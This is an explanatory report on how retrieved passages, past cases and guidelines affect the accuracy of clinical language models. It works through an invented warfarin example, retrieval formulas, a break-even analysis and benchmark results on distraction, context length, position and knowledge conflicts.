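# How retrieved past cases and guidance change the clinical decisions of language models

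## How past cases and guidance reach a clinical language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. It can answer a medical question from what it learned in training, which researchers call its built-in knowledge. In many clinical systems, a search program first looks through a store of documents for text related to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), changes the prompt for each question but leaves the model itself unchanged.

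Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) dates from 2020. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave two reasons for using it in medicine: models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, and their training text may predate the latest guidelines. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) added that clinicians need sources they can check, and that training does not supply a newly revised guideline, a hospital's own protocol or the patient's record. Extra text can also lead a model away from a right answer, so it matters what the search returns.

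An invented example shows how the search works. A 78-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, because atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) puts her at risk of a stroke. She also has heart failure and chronic kidney disease. She came into hospital with a urinary infection and has just started the antibiotic co-trimoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect. Doctors track that effect with a blood test called the INR. Clots can form if the INR is too low, and she may bleed if it is too high. On the day she goes home, her doctor asks the model what dose of warfarin she should take and when to repeat the test.

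### From documents to prompt

Developers do most of the work before anyone asks a question. They gather the documents and split them into short pieces, or chunks, because a whole textbook would take up too much of the prompt and make the relevant paragraph hard to find. Xiong and colleagues created 54.2 million chunks from 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, 9,330 articles from the clinical reference StatPearls, 18 medical textbooks and the English Wikipedia. They kept each abstract whole, cut the textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters and made each StatPearls paragraph a separate chunk.

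A badly placed cut can separate a recommendation from its exception, or the words "this dose" from the name of the drug. Developers have several partial remedies. Xiong and colleagues attached the article's headings to every StatPearls paragraph. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* split two German guidelines on stroke and narrowed neck arteries at sentence boundaries, which produced 770 chunks. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology* overlapped neighbouring chunks by 100 characters in every 500, so that a sentence cut short in one chunk may appear whole in the next.

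The search program then needs a way to compare the question with millions of chunks. One way is to compare meanings. A second, smaller neural network, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers (1,536 of them in the coronary study). It has learned to give texts of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. When the question arrives, the same process turns it into a vector too, and the program scores each chunk by the cosine of the angle between the two:

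cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and the bars stand for a vector's length. If vectors had only two numbers and the question's vector were (3, 4), a chunk at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a chunk at (4, −3) would score 0. This method can match "blood thinner" with "anticoagulant" even though they share no words.

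Which texts count as similar depends on how the embedding model was trained. MedCPT, which several of the medical studies use, was trained on 255 million clicks from PubMed's search logs. Its similarity scores therefore reflect which articles people opened after a search, and that is only a rough guide to which passage would answer a dosing question.

The older way is to compare words. Its standard formula is BM25, which Li and Zhu (2026), in *MRAG*, describe as a refinement of simple word counting. For each word t in the question, BM25 adds to a chunk's score:

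rarity(t) × f × (a + 1) / (f + a × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here, f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, and a and b are settings the developer chooses. The rarity term gives "co-trimoxazole" far more weight than "patient". The fraction makes each repetition add less than the one before. With a = 1.2 and a chunk of average length, one occurrence gives 1, two give about 1.4, and the value can't exceed 2.2 however often the word occurs. The length term stops long chunks from ranking higher merely because they contain more words. BM25 is good at finding exact drug names, but it misses passages that say the same thing in other words.

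Many systems use both methods. Xiong and colleagues merged the ranked lists from different search methods with a rule that favours chunks placed high on more than one list. With one method or both, the program ends up with a single ranking and keeps the k chunks with the highest scores. Studies don't agree on a value for k. The coronary study used 5, Kim and colleagues used 16, Xiong and colleagues used 32, and the system in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* used 20.

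Assembling the prompt is the simplest step. Xiong and colleagues' template opens with an instruction to act as a medical expert and use the relevant documents. The retrieved chunks come next, followed by the question, the answer options and a request to reason step by step before choosing. Removing the documents and the mention of them gives the no-retrieval baseline, in which the same model answers the same questions without retrieved text. Xiong and colleagues also did not give the search program the answer options, since a doctor treating a patient has no such list to search with.

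Some systems change this sequence. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, each model reworded the question before the search. In agentic retrieval, the model runs searches itself, reads the results and decides whether to search again.

### Four kinds of retrieved item

A retrieved item is any single piece of text that the search returns. These items vary widely, and for the woman on warfarin, different kinds would contribute different parts of an answer.

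Research papers and textbooks explain how drugs and diseases behave. *Med-R³* (2025) describes a store built from papers, encyclopedia entries, books and guidelines, in which papers add recent findings and textbooks add structured, validated knowledge. For this patient, a pharmacology chapter could explain why co-trimoxazole raises the INR and why heart failure can make a person more sensitive to warfarin. The same search would probably also return a trial comparing warfarin with newer drugs, a page on warfarin in pregnancy and an account of its early use as rat poison, none of which helps with her dose. Items that do not help answer the question and may mislead the model are called distractors. Similarity scores cannot reliably screen them out, because they measure resemblance to the question, and an answer need not resemble its question. Kim and colleagues describe a search on whether poison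 ivy is contagious that returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

Guideline excerpts say what clinicians ought to do. A good excerpt for atrial fibrillation would give the target INR range and advice on monitoring when an interacting drug is added. A passage on patients with mechanical heart valves, some of whom need a higher INR, is a dangerous distractor because it may match the atrial fibrillation passage almost word for word. A superseded edition of the right guideline is no easier to spot.

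A third kind of item is the past case, the record of an earlier patient or question together with its outcome or answer. Ou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue for using past cases in *Experience Retrieval-Augmentation with Electronic Health Records Enables Accurate Discharge QA*. In their own warfarin example, conventional retrieval finds the standard dose, which doesn't help a patient whose other conditions call for a different one. Their system first finds similar patients, then searches the discharge reports of the closest matches for relevant passages. To measure how similar two patients are, it compares their coded diagnoses, drugs and procedures separately. For each type, it divides the number of codes the patients share by the number of different codes they have between them, and it combines the three results in a weighted sum. If the woman's diagnoses are atrial fibrillation, heart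 failure, kidney disease and a urinary infection, and an earlier patient had atrial fibrillation, heart failure and diabetes, the two share 2 of 5 diagnoses and score 0.4 for diagnoses.

The record of an earlier patient with the same heart and kidney trouble who took the same antibiotic could show how far doctors cut the warfarin dose and how the INR then changed. But a man with her three chronic conditions who came in with a broken hip might score higher, and his record wouldn't help set her dose if his surgeons stopped warfarin because of the operation. Records also show what doctors did, which may not have been the best choice.

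The fourth kind is the lesson, a short rule distilled from an earlier case, which papers also call an experience or a principle. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a hospital in which language models play both patients and doctors, and it stores cases and lessons separately. When the model playing the doctor answers correctly, the system stores the case with its reasoning. When the model answers wrongly, it compares its answer with the right one and writes a general principle. The system stores that principle only if the model then gets the same question right with the principle in its prompt. For a new patient, the system finds the three closest cases and the three closest lessons by cosine similarity, and a language model discards any lesson it judges unhelpful.

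A useful lesson for this patient might be "When a patient on warfarin starts an antibiotic, check the INR within days." A lesson about starting warfarin cautiously in frail older people would seem just as relevant, but it wouldn't apply because she has taken the drug for years. A lesson is short and easy to apply, but it usually omits the details that would show when it doesn't apply.

### The patient's own record

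The woman's usual dose, recent INR results and any earlier bleeding are in her own record, not in these items, and that record may be too long to put in the prompt. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) sampled 68 patients at Stanford and found a median of 400 notes per patient, ranging from 102 to 9,319. Records often exceed even the largest context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. They are also hard to search. Clinicians copy old notes into new ones, so the same finding appears many times, and one note may mix events from this admission with events from years ago.

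BM25, vector search and models that search repeatedly also work within a single patient's record. An INR of 3.6 found there is a fact about the patient, if the date is right. The same value in another patient's notes is at best a hint, and a model that confuses the two has made a serious error.

### Precision and coverage

Two measures of search quality come up throughout the studies. Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant. Coverage is the share of the facts needed for a good answer that appear in the retrieved items.

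Suppose the search for the woman on warfarin runs over papers, textbooks and guidelines, and returns 16 passages. Her doctor needs eight facts.

| Fact needed | Likely place | In the 16 passages? |
|---|---|---|
| INR range to aim for | Guideline | Yes, in two of them |
| Co-trimoxazole strengthens warfarin | Textbook or paper | Yes, in one |
| Heart failure can raise sensitivity to warfarin | Textbook or paper | Yes, in one |
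| How far to lower the dose | Guideline or past case | No |
| When to repeat the INR | Guideline or lesson | No |
| What to do when the antibiotic stops | Guideline or lesson | No |
| Her dose before admission | Her own record | No |
| Her latest INR results | Her own record | No |

Four of the 16 passages are relevant, so precision is 4/16, or 25%. They supply three of the eight facts, so coverage is 3/8, or 37.5%. If all 16 passages gave only the INR range, precision would be 100% but coverage would be 12.5%. Raising k never lowers coverage, because the passages already retrieved are kept, but it usually lowers precision, because later passages tend to be weaker matches. This search can find at most six of the eight facts, however large k is, because the other two are only in her record.

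Kim and colleagues used measures of this kind with medically trained judges. They drew up 1,924 "must-have statements" for 200 questions, or nearly ten per question. Each statement was a single fact essential to an adequate answer. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one statement, even partially. This rule is fairly generous, so low scores are stronger evidence of poor retrieval.

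### The tests

Most experiments in this field use one of four types of test.

Licensing and entrance exams are the most common tests. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which draws on medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Many of its questions describe a patient at length and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) introduced a dataset of more than 194,000 mostly short questions from Indian medical entrance exams. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models have largely mastered the older tests of medical recall, and points to harder ones such as MedXpertQA, which tests expert-level reasoning.

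The second type is research questions. In *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), the model reads a study's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe to a question such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. The abstract is oracle context, meaning text that the testers chose because they know it contains what the question needs. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstract, so the system had to find the evidence itself. Their store of PubMed abstracts may well include the study a question was based on, which makes this an unusually favourable test for retrieval.

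Medical journals publish case challenges, which are difficult real cases presented as quizzes. Kim and colleagues used 1,278 of them from *JAMA*, covering eight specialties.

Tests on hospital records come closest to clinical practice. Ou and colleagues built DischargeQA from a large hospital database. Its 1,280 questions cover the diagnoses, drugs and instructions that belong in a patient's discharge papers. Kim and colleagues had models list possible diagnoses for 2,019 dermatology consultations, with no options to choose from. Cahoon and colleagues' 508 questions ask what a doctor admitting a patient would want to know from the earlier notes. For 63 of them, the oldest evidence lies more than 180,000 tokens (words or parts of words) back in the record.

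## Why more context can help or hurt

The search for the woman on warfarin returned 16 passages, which contained three of the eight facts her doctor needed. The system's developer could try to find more by raising k, the number of retrieved items in the prompt. A longer list might include the passage on how far to lower the dose, but it would almost certainly also include more pages on pregnancy, heart valves and rat poison.

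### The trade-off in k

Coverage rises quickly at first and then slowly. The search program puts its best matches at the top, so the first few items are the most likely to contain a needed fact. Further down, relevant passages often repeat earlier ones, and some facts are missing from the store altogether. Precision keeps falling as passages are added. For the 200 medical questions that Kim and colleagues studied, the top 16 passages supplied 40.7% of the must-have facts, and only 21.8% of the passages were relevant. A model given all 16 therefore received, on average, three or four relevant passages and twelve or thirteen irrelevant ones.

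Accuracy can keep rising for a while as precision falls. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a test on the collected writings of single authors, accuracy improved as the number of retrieved passages (k) rose from 5 to 10 to 15, although most of the added passages were plausible but supported nothing. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) tested much larger values of k with four models, and accuracy first rose and then declined. In *LongRAG* (2024), the most extreme case, retrieving 200 short passages reached 91% recall, but the final answers still got worse. The paper attributes this to "hard negatives", passages that closely resemble an answer to the question without containing one.

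More context can also make citations worse. In a 50-question pilot in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the share of answers that were both correct and correctly cited fell for every model as k grew. A clinician checking the source would notice an incorrect citation even when the answer is right.

### When retrieval breaks even

A short formula shows how these effects combine. Let C(k) be the chance that the k retrieved items contain all the evidence a question needs. This is stricter than coverage. The warfarin search has a coverage of 37.5%, but it counts as a failure here because five facts are missing. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a language model to make this yes-or-no judgement, asking it whether the documents are enough to infer the answer.

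Let h(k) be the model's accuracy on questions where the evidence arrived, and m(k) its accuracy where it did not. Every question belongs to one group or the other, so overall accuracy is:

A(k) = C(k) × h(k) + (1 − C(k)) × m(k)

This is true by definition. *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) derives a similar split for wrong answers.

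Now let a be the accuracy of the no-retrieval baseline. Retrieval helps when A is greater than a. Dropping the (k) for brevity:

C × h + (1 − C) × m > a

m + C × (h − m) > a

C > (a − m) / (h − m)

The last step assumes that h is larger than m, meaning that the evidence helps. The right-hand side is the break-even point, the lowest C at which retrieval is worthwhile.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 0.70 without retrieval, and its developer tries three values of k.

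| k | C | h | m | A | Break-even C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.708 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.728 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.667 | 0.86 |

One passage barely helps. Five passages add 2.8 points to the baseline, and 20 subtract 3.3 from it. Retrieving 20 passages instead of 5 brings in more evidence, raising C from 0.55 to 0.62, which would have added 1.1 points if h and m had stayed the same. But the extra text lowers both h and m, which takes away 7.2 points. Another model might lose less from the same text, so there is no single best k. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* that the best k differed from model to model on medical exam questions.

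The condition can also be written as a gain set against a loss:

C × (h − a) > (1 − C) × (a − m)

The left side is the model's gain on questions where the search retrieves the evidence, and the right side is its loss on the others. A model with a higher baseline already answers many of the questions that the evidence would help with, so its gain, h − a, tends to be smaller. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stronger model scores 0.90 alone. With five passages, it scores 0.92 when the evidence is there and 0.84 when it isn't. Useless text lowers its score by 6 points, the same as for the first model, but useful text raises it by only 2 points instead of 10. Its break-even C is therefore 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. The search that helped the first model, with C at 0.55, would lower this model's score from 0.90 to 0.884.

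If the stronger model were also less affected by useless text, with m at 0.88, the break-even point would drop to 0.50 and retrieval would add 0.2 points. So to benefit from retrieval, a strong model needs either a better search or more resistance to bad results. Even a perfect search could add only 2 points here.

Real results fit this pattern. Across five sets of medical questions, Kim and colleagues found that conventional retrieval raised the mean accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by 2.1 points and lowered that of the much stronger GPT-5.4 by 2.6. They did not report h and m for these tests, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from smaller gains or from larger losses.

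### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats evidence as all or nothing, but partial evidence is often useful. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a model answered questions that each drew on several passages, with zero to four of those passages provided. Its answers improved as it received more of the relevant passages. For the woman on warfarin, a passage on the interaction with co-trimoxazole would improve the advice even though it would not determine the dose.

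A passage can also help without containing any of the answer. Given the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that adding a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia made the model more likely to answer "Spanish". Where this happens often enough, m is higher than a, and retrieval helps at any value of C.

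Because h and m are measured on different questions, the difference between them may partly reflect how hard those questions are. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), a study of fact-checking, found that a model's explanations were accurate 80.4% of the time when the top ten passages held all the evidence and 67.6% of the time when they did not. Some of that 12.8-point gap may arise because claims with evidence that is easy to find are easier to check. Kim and colleagues' data show this pattern in medicine. Without retrieval, GPT-4o included 58.1% of the must-have facts that the search would later miss, and between 63% and 64% of those it would find. A fair test therefore needs a separate no-retrieval baseline for each group.

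The formula also weights every wrong answer equally, whether it is a harmless slip or a dangerous dose. It gives no credit for deferral, in which the model passes the case to a clinician instead of deciding.

It also doesn't explain why h and m fall. Researchers have isolated four causes: the length of the context, the position of information within it, misleading passages, and conflicts with what the model knows. They tested these mostly with general knowledge, maths and science questions. The only medical material was some subjects in one multiple-choice test and drug data in one experiment on position. This report covers clinical tests with added noise later. On average, newer models lose much less from length alone, and they have reduced part of the loss from position. There is much less evidence of progress on misleading passages and conflicts with the model's knowledge.

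### Passages that look relevant

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to grade-school maths problems, and accuracy fell sharply. Telling the model to ignore such information helped. They didn't show which kinds of extra text reduce accuracy most.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found a way to measure this. They showed a model a question with one passage that did not contain the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage was no use. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

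distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

They labelled passages above 0.8 as hard distractors and those below 0.2 as weak ones. Then they paired one distractor with the passage that held the answer, tried both orders and averaged the results. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of seven open models, got 81.1% right with the correct passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 75.2% with a hard one. Across the seven models, one hard distractor lowered accuracy by between 6 and 11 points. In the formula, this is a drop in h, since the correct passage was always present.

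In one of their examples, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*, while the distractor describes it as a common misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, was given both passages and answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Medical texts contain many sentences that, like the distractor, restate a false belief to correct it, such as a warning that a drug was once thought safe in pregnancy.

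Better search does not remove the problem and may make it worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than lower-ranked ones. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. An irrelevant passage ranks high because it looks like an answer, which also makes it more likely to mislead the model. A better search engine therefore raises C but makes the remaining errors more harmful.

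The kind of distractor matters just as much for stronger models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared random documents with distractors that a language model had written for each question. On one set of questions that require several documents, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 84% with clean prompts, 81% with a random document and 33% with a purpose-written distractor. Purpose-written distractors probably do more harm than most of what a search returns. Results also varied widely by question set and model. Gemini fell only from 65.6% to 64.0% on another set, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model, lost less than 5 points on the questions where Gemini lost 51.

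Some of the harm comes from text unrelated to the question. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced this harm inside older open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Placing "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. A drop of 2.3 cuts a word's odds about tenfold if the other scores stay the same. Part of the interference ran through about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of a model's total. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Blocking these ten or so heads' access to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, on average over four tasks, and largely preserved the benefit of useful text.

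Training can also reduce distraction. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that documents without the answer cut an 80-billion-parameter model's scores by 30–40% relative to having no documents. Training the model on questions accompanied by irrelevant text reduced the loss to 10%. So a model from late 2026 can still have this weakness unless its developers train against it.

### The length of the prompt

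A prompt with 20 passages is longer than one with five, and the extra length may itself hurt performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. They put each problem's evidence first and its question last, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between.

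With essays as filler between the evidence and the question, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite both word for word in 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that includes some medical subjects, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The team then replaced the essays with blank space, and finally masked the filler so that the model could not read it and only the distance between evidence and question remained. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on MMLU fell from 62.8% to 41.7% and Mistral-7B's from 53.8% to 42.0%.

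Few retrieval prompts are that long, since twenty chunks of 1,000 characters come to roughly 5,000 tokens. But Llama had already lost 11.3 points with 3,750 masked tokens, so the effect matters for a small model at ordinary values of k.

Larger models' scores declined much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9, although GPT-4o lost 7.0 on maths problems. The figures for Claude are hard to use because two of its four rows are identical and the paper names two different versions. Du and colleagues also tried having the model copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from that copy in a new, short prompt. This raised Mistral's score on maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of distracting essays.

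The best evidence on newer models, *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), suggests that meaningless text now has little effect on their average accuracy. The researchers put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four general tests, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. Average accuracy moved by no more than 0.9 points on any test for GPT-5.5, and by no more than 2.1 points for GPT-5.4.

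Accuracy on individual questions changed more than the average did. The team asked each question 20 times with the filler and 20 times without, and corrected for chance variation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26.2 points on the 10% of questions where the filler hurt it most. That loss lowers the average over all questions by only about 2.6 points, and small gains on other questions offset part of it. On the same test, GPT-5.5 lost 10.0 points on its worst-affected 10% of questions, and Mistral Large 3 lost 47.3.

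The questions whose answers changed differed from model to model, with no correlation between models. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted whether its answer would change, but not in which direction. More reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a clinic, two patients with equally clear notes could get answers of different quality because of text unrelated to either of them, and comparing averages would not reveal this.

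### Position in the prompt

Models can also miss evidence because of where it appears in the prompt. Experiments from 2023 found that models used information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Dynamic Context Selection found that even with only five passages, answers were best when the relevant ones came last and worst when they came in the middle. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the weakness in the middle was strongest in shorter prompts, while in longer ones accuracy declined when the evidence came early.

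Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, compared older and newer models from the same companies. They placed a maths problem at the end or in the middle of a prompt filled with other maths problems, and ran 50 trials for each condition. When the other problems came with worked solutions and the prompt was 64,000 tokens long, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% with the problem at the end to 8% with it in the middle. The accuracy of its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%. Position hardly affected the accuracy of three other new models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

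Position still mattered when the filler was problems without solutions. All four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points when the target problem was in the middle of the prompt. Repeating the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt brought every model back to within 4 points of its score at its best position.

This test is harsher than most retrieval because it moves the question as well as the evidence, whereas a typical medical prompt puts the question after the passages. It is still relevant to prompts made up of past cases, because when the question was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a neighbouring problem.

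Simple lookups are easier. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) asked Claude for the result recorded for a given drug, biological target and laboratory test, and found that it did no worse on facts in the middle of the context, even when the facts filled 97.5% of its context window. Each question had exactly one matching entry, which is rare in clinical notes because they contain copied passages and conflicting dates.

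The position of a passage may matter less in practice than the controlled experiments suggest. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that, for more than 60% of questions, the top ten real search results included at least one highly distracting passage. A favoured position increases the influence of distracting passages as well as relevant ones, so the two effects largely cancel out. Arranging the passages to suit the model's positional preferences worked no better than shuffling them. Developers would probably gain more by removing distracting passages than by reordering the list.

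### Conflict with what the model already knows

The retrieved text may contradict the model's built-in knowledge. The model should then change its answer if the text is correct and applies to the case, and otherwise keep its original answer.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested the second case with 959 non-medical multiple-choice questions. A typical question asks for California's minimum wage on a date in 2015. One passage gives the correct figure, another truthfully gives the 2016 figure, and a third falsely gives the 2016 figure as the one for 2015. Both misleading passages thus point to the same wrong answer. The study tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and looked only at questions that each model had answered correctly without any passage.

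| Text in the prompt | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True passage about another date, place or thing | 29.3% |
| False passage | 75.4% |
| Correct passage and the true but inapplicable one | 0.9% |
| Correct passage and the false one | 21.0% |

True but inapplicable passages are the more worrying kind for medicine because no fact-check would catch them. A recommendation for patients with mechanical heart valves can be accurate but irrelevant to a patient without one, and an old edition of a guideline is still an accurate record of what it once advised. When asked directly whether a passage applied to the question, the models recognised only 62.4% of the inapplicable ones. Even after recognising one, they chose the answer it supported 20.3% of the time.

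Adding the correct passage nearly removed this kind of error, which is a strong argument for raising C. It helped less against false text, where the order of the passages mattered. Models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct passage came first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, also found a bias towards earlier evidence when they gave seven models contradictory passages.

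Telling the models to use only applicable text, and otherwise decline to answer, roughly halved the errors caused by inapplicable passages, mainly because the models declined far more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy even when the correct passage was present. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting correct answers, misled answers and refusals together.

Models can also err in the other direction, by keeping a wrong answer they already had. *Task Matters* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model was more likely to keep its original wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text, even in a distractor. This limits h, because the model doesn't act on the evidence it receives.

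Several techniques make a model rely more on the text it is given. Contrastive decoding, for example, compares the model's word probabilities with and without the text and amplifies the difference. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) reports that when the text was wrong, models using such methods kept their correct answers less than 6% of the time. A method that adjusts the text's influence word by word raised this to only 16% to 33%.

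*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that no fixed rule can work, because the right amount of trust depends on how often the retrieved text is right in the place where the system runs. It treats the choice as a problem in probability:

odds that the text is right = usual odds in this setting × strength of the evidence in this case

Suppose that in one hospital, the retrieved text is right in nine out of ten cases where it conflicts with the model's own answer. The usual odds are 9 to 1 in the text's favor, so the model should overrule it only when the evidence for its own answer is more than nine times as strong as the evidence for the text's. In a second hospital, which has left old guidelines in its store, the text might be right only half the time. There, the same model given the same passage should follow whichever side has the better evidence.

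## Benchmark experiments that vary how much is retrieved

To find out how much text helps a model, researchers ask it the same questions with no retrieved passages, then with one, five or fifty. Most use exam questions, because each has an agreed answer and a program can mark thousands of them.

### The first large benchmark

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison in medicine. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, has 7,663 questions from five tests. Three are exams (MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU), and two ask about research findings (PubMedQA and BioASQ). Their retrieval software, MedRAG, placed 32 passages in each prompt.

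The paper reports relative gains of up to 18%. The largest was for GPT-3.5, whose average score rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, or 10.9 points. The other five models gained between 1% and 13%. With retrieval, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral came close to GPT-4's score without retrieval. These averages combine two kinds of test, and results differed greatly between them.

| Test | Questions | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with retrieval | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieval |
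|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 1,089 | 72.9 | 75.5 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 55.3 | 58.0 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 36.0 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 70.6 |
| BioASQ | 618 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| Average of the five tests | | 60.7 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 80.0 |

Nearly nine-tenths of GPT-3.5's average gain came from the two research tests, which contain only 15% of the questions. GPT-4 improved on those two tests and got worse on all three exams. The average gives each test the same weight. If every question counted equally instead, GPT-4's gain would shrink from 6.5 points to 0.4, and GPT-3.5's from 10.9 to 5.5.

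Retrieval had a lot of room to improve scores on the research tests. PubMedQA has three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%, and GPT-3.5 scored only 36% without retrieval. The search ranked the abstract the question came from first for 79.6% of PubMedQA questions. MedQA is closer to clinical work because it includes long descriptions of patients, and retrieval lowered the MedQA scores of five of the six models.

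The choice of source also mattered. On BioASQ, GPT-3.5 scored 74.3% alone, 88.5% with passages from PubMed, and 60.7% with passages that the same search method picked from textbooks.

Xiong and colleagues then varied the number of passages from 1 to 64, using only GPT-3.5. On the exams, each doubling up to 32 passages raised scores by roughly the same amount, but with eight or fewer, retrieval could make the model miss questions it could answer without it. Scores could also fall beyond 32. On PubMedQA, accuracy was high with a single passage and fell as more were added. On BioASQ, it rose sharply with the first passage and kept rising.

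The break-even formula accounts for most of this. C is the chance that the retrieved text contains the evidence. For PubMedQA, C is already about 0.8 with one passage, so more passages can add little and can distract the model. An exam question may need a fact that no single passage states, so C starts low and the first few passages are mostly noise.

### Five open models and four stores

In June 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues published a broader test with a less favourable result. They tested five open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten sets of questions. Of the four stores they searched, two held expert material (PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks), and two held Yahoo Answers posts and HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies. They searched each store with BM25, with an older word-counting method called TF-IDF, with MedCPT, and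 with BM25 and MedCPT combined. The model always received five passages.

Their results on the three multiple-choice exams, averaged, were as follows.

| Model | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | HealthCareMagic | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
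| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 82.3 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 84.0 |

The abstract describes "small and inconsistent improvements", typically within 1–2 points, but on these exams retrieval lowered 18 of the 20 scores, and Mistral-7B lost between 3.4 and 7.1 points. Llama-3.1-70B lost 4.1 points with HealthCareMagic and 2.8 with textbooks, although the paper reports that the two large models stayed within 1–2 points of their baselines in all conditions.

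A second table in the paper reports the four search methods separately, and its results for retrieval are even worse. Of its 80 combinations of model, store and search method, only Llama-3.1-70B with MedCPT and PubMed beats the no-retrieval baseline, by 0.1 points. The two tables don't quite agree, because each figure in the first is at least as high as the best of the four corresponding figures in the second. The first table therefore can't show averages over the search methods. It probably shows the best search method for each exam, which would make retrieval look better.

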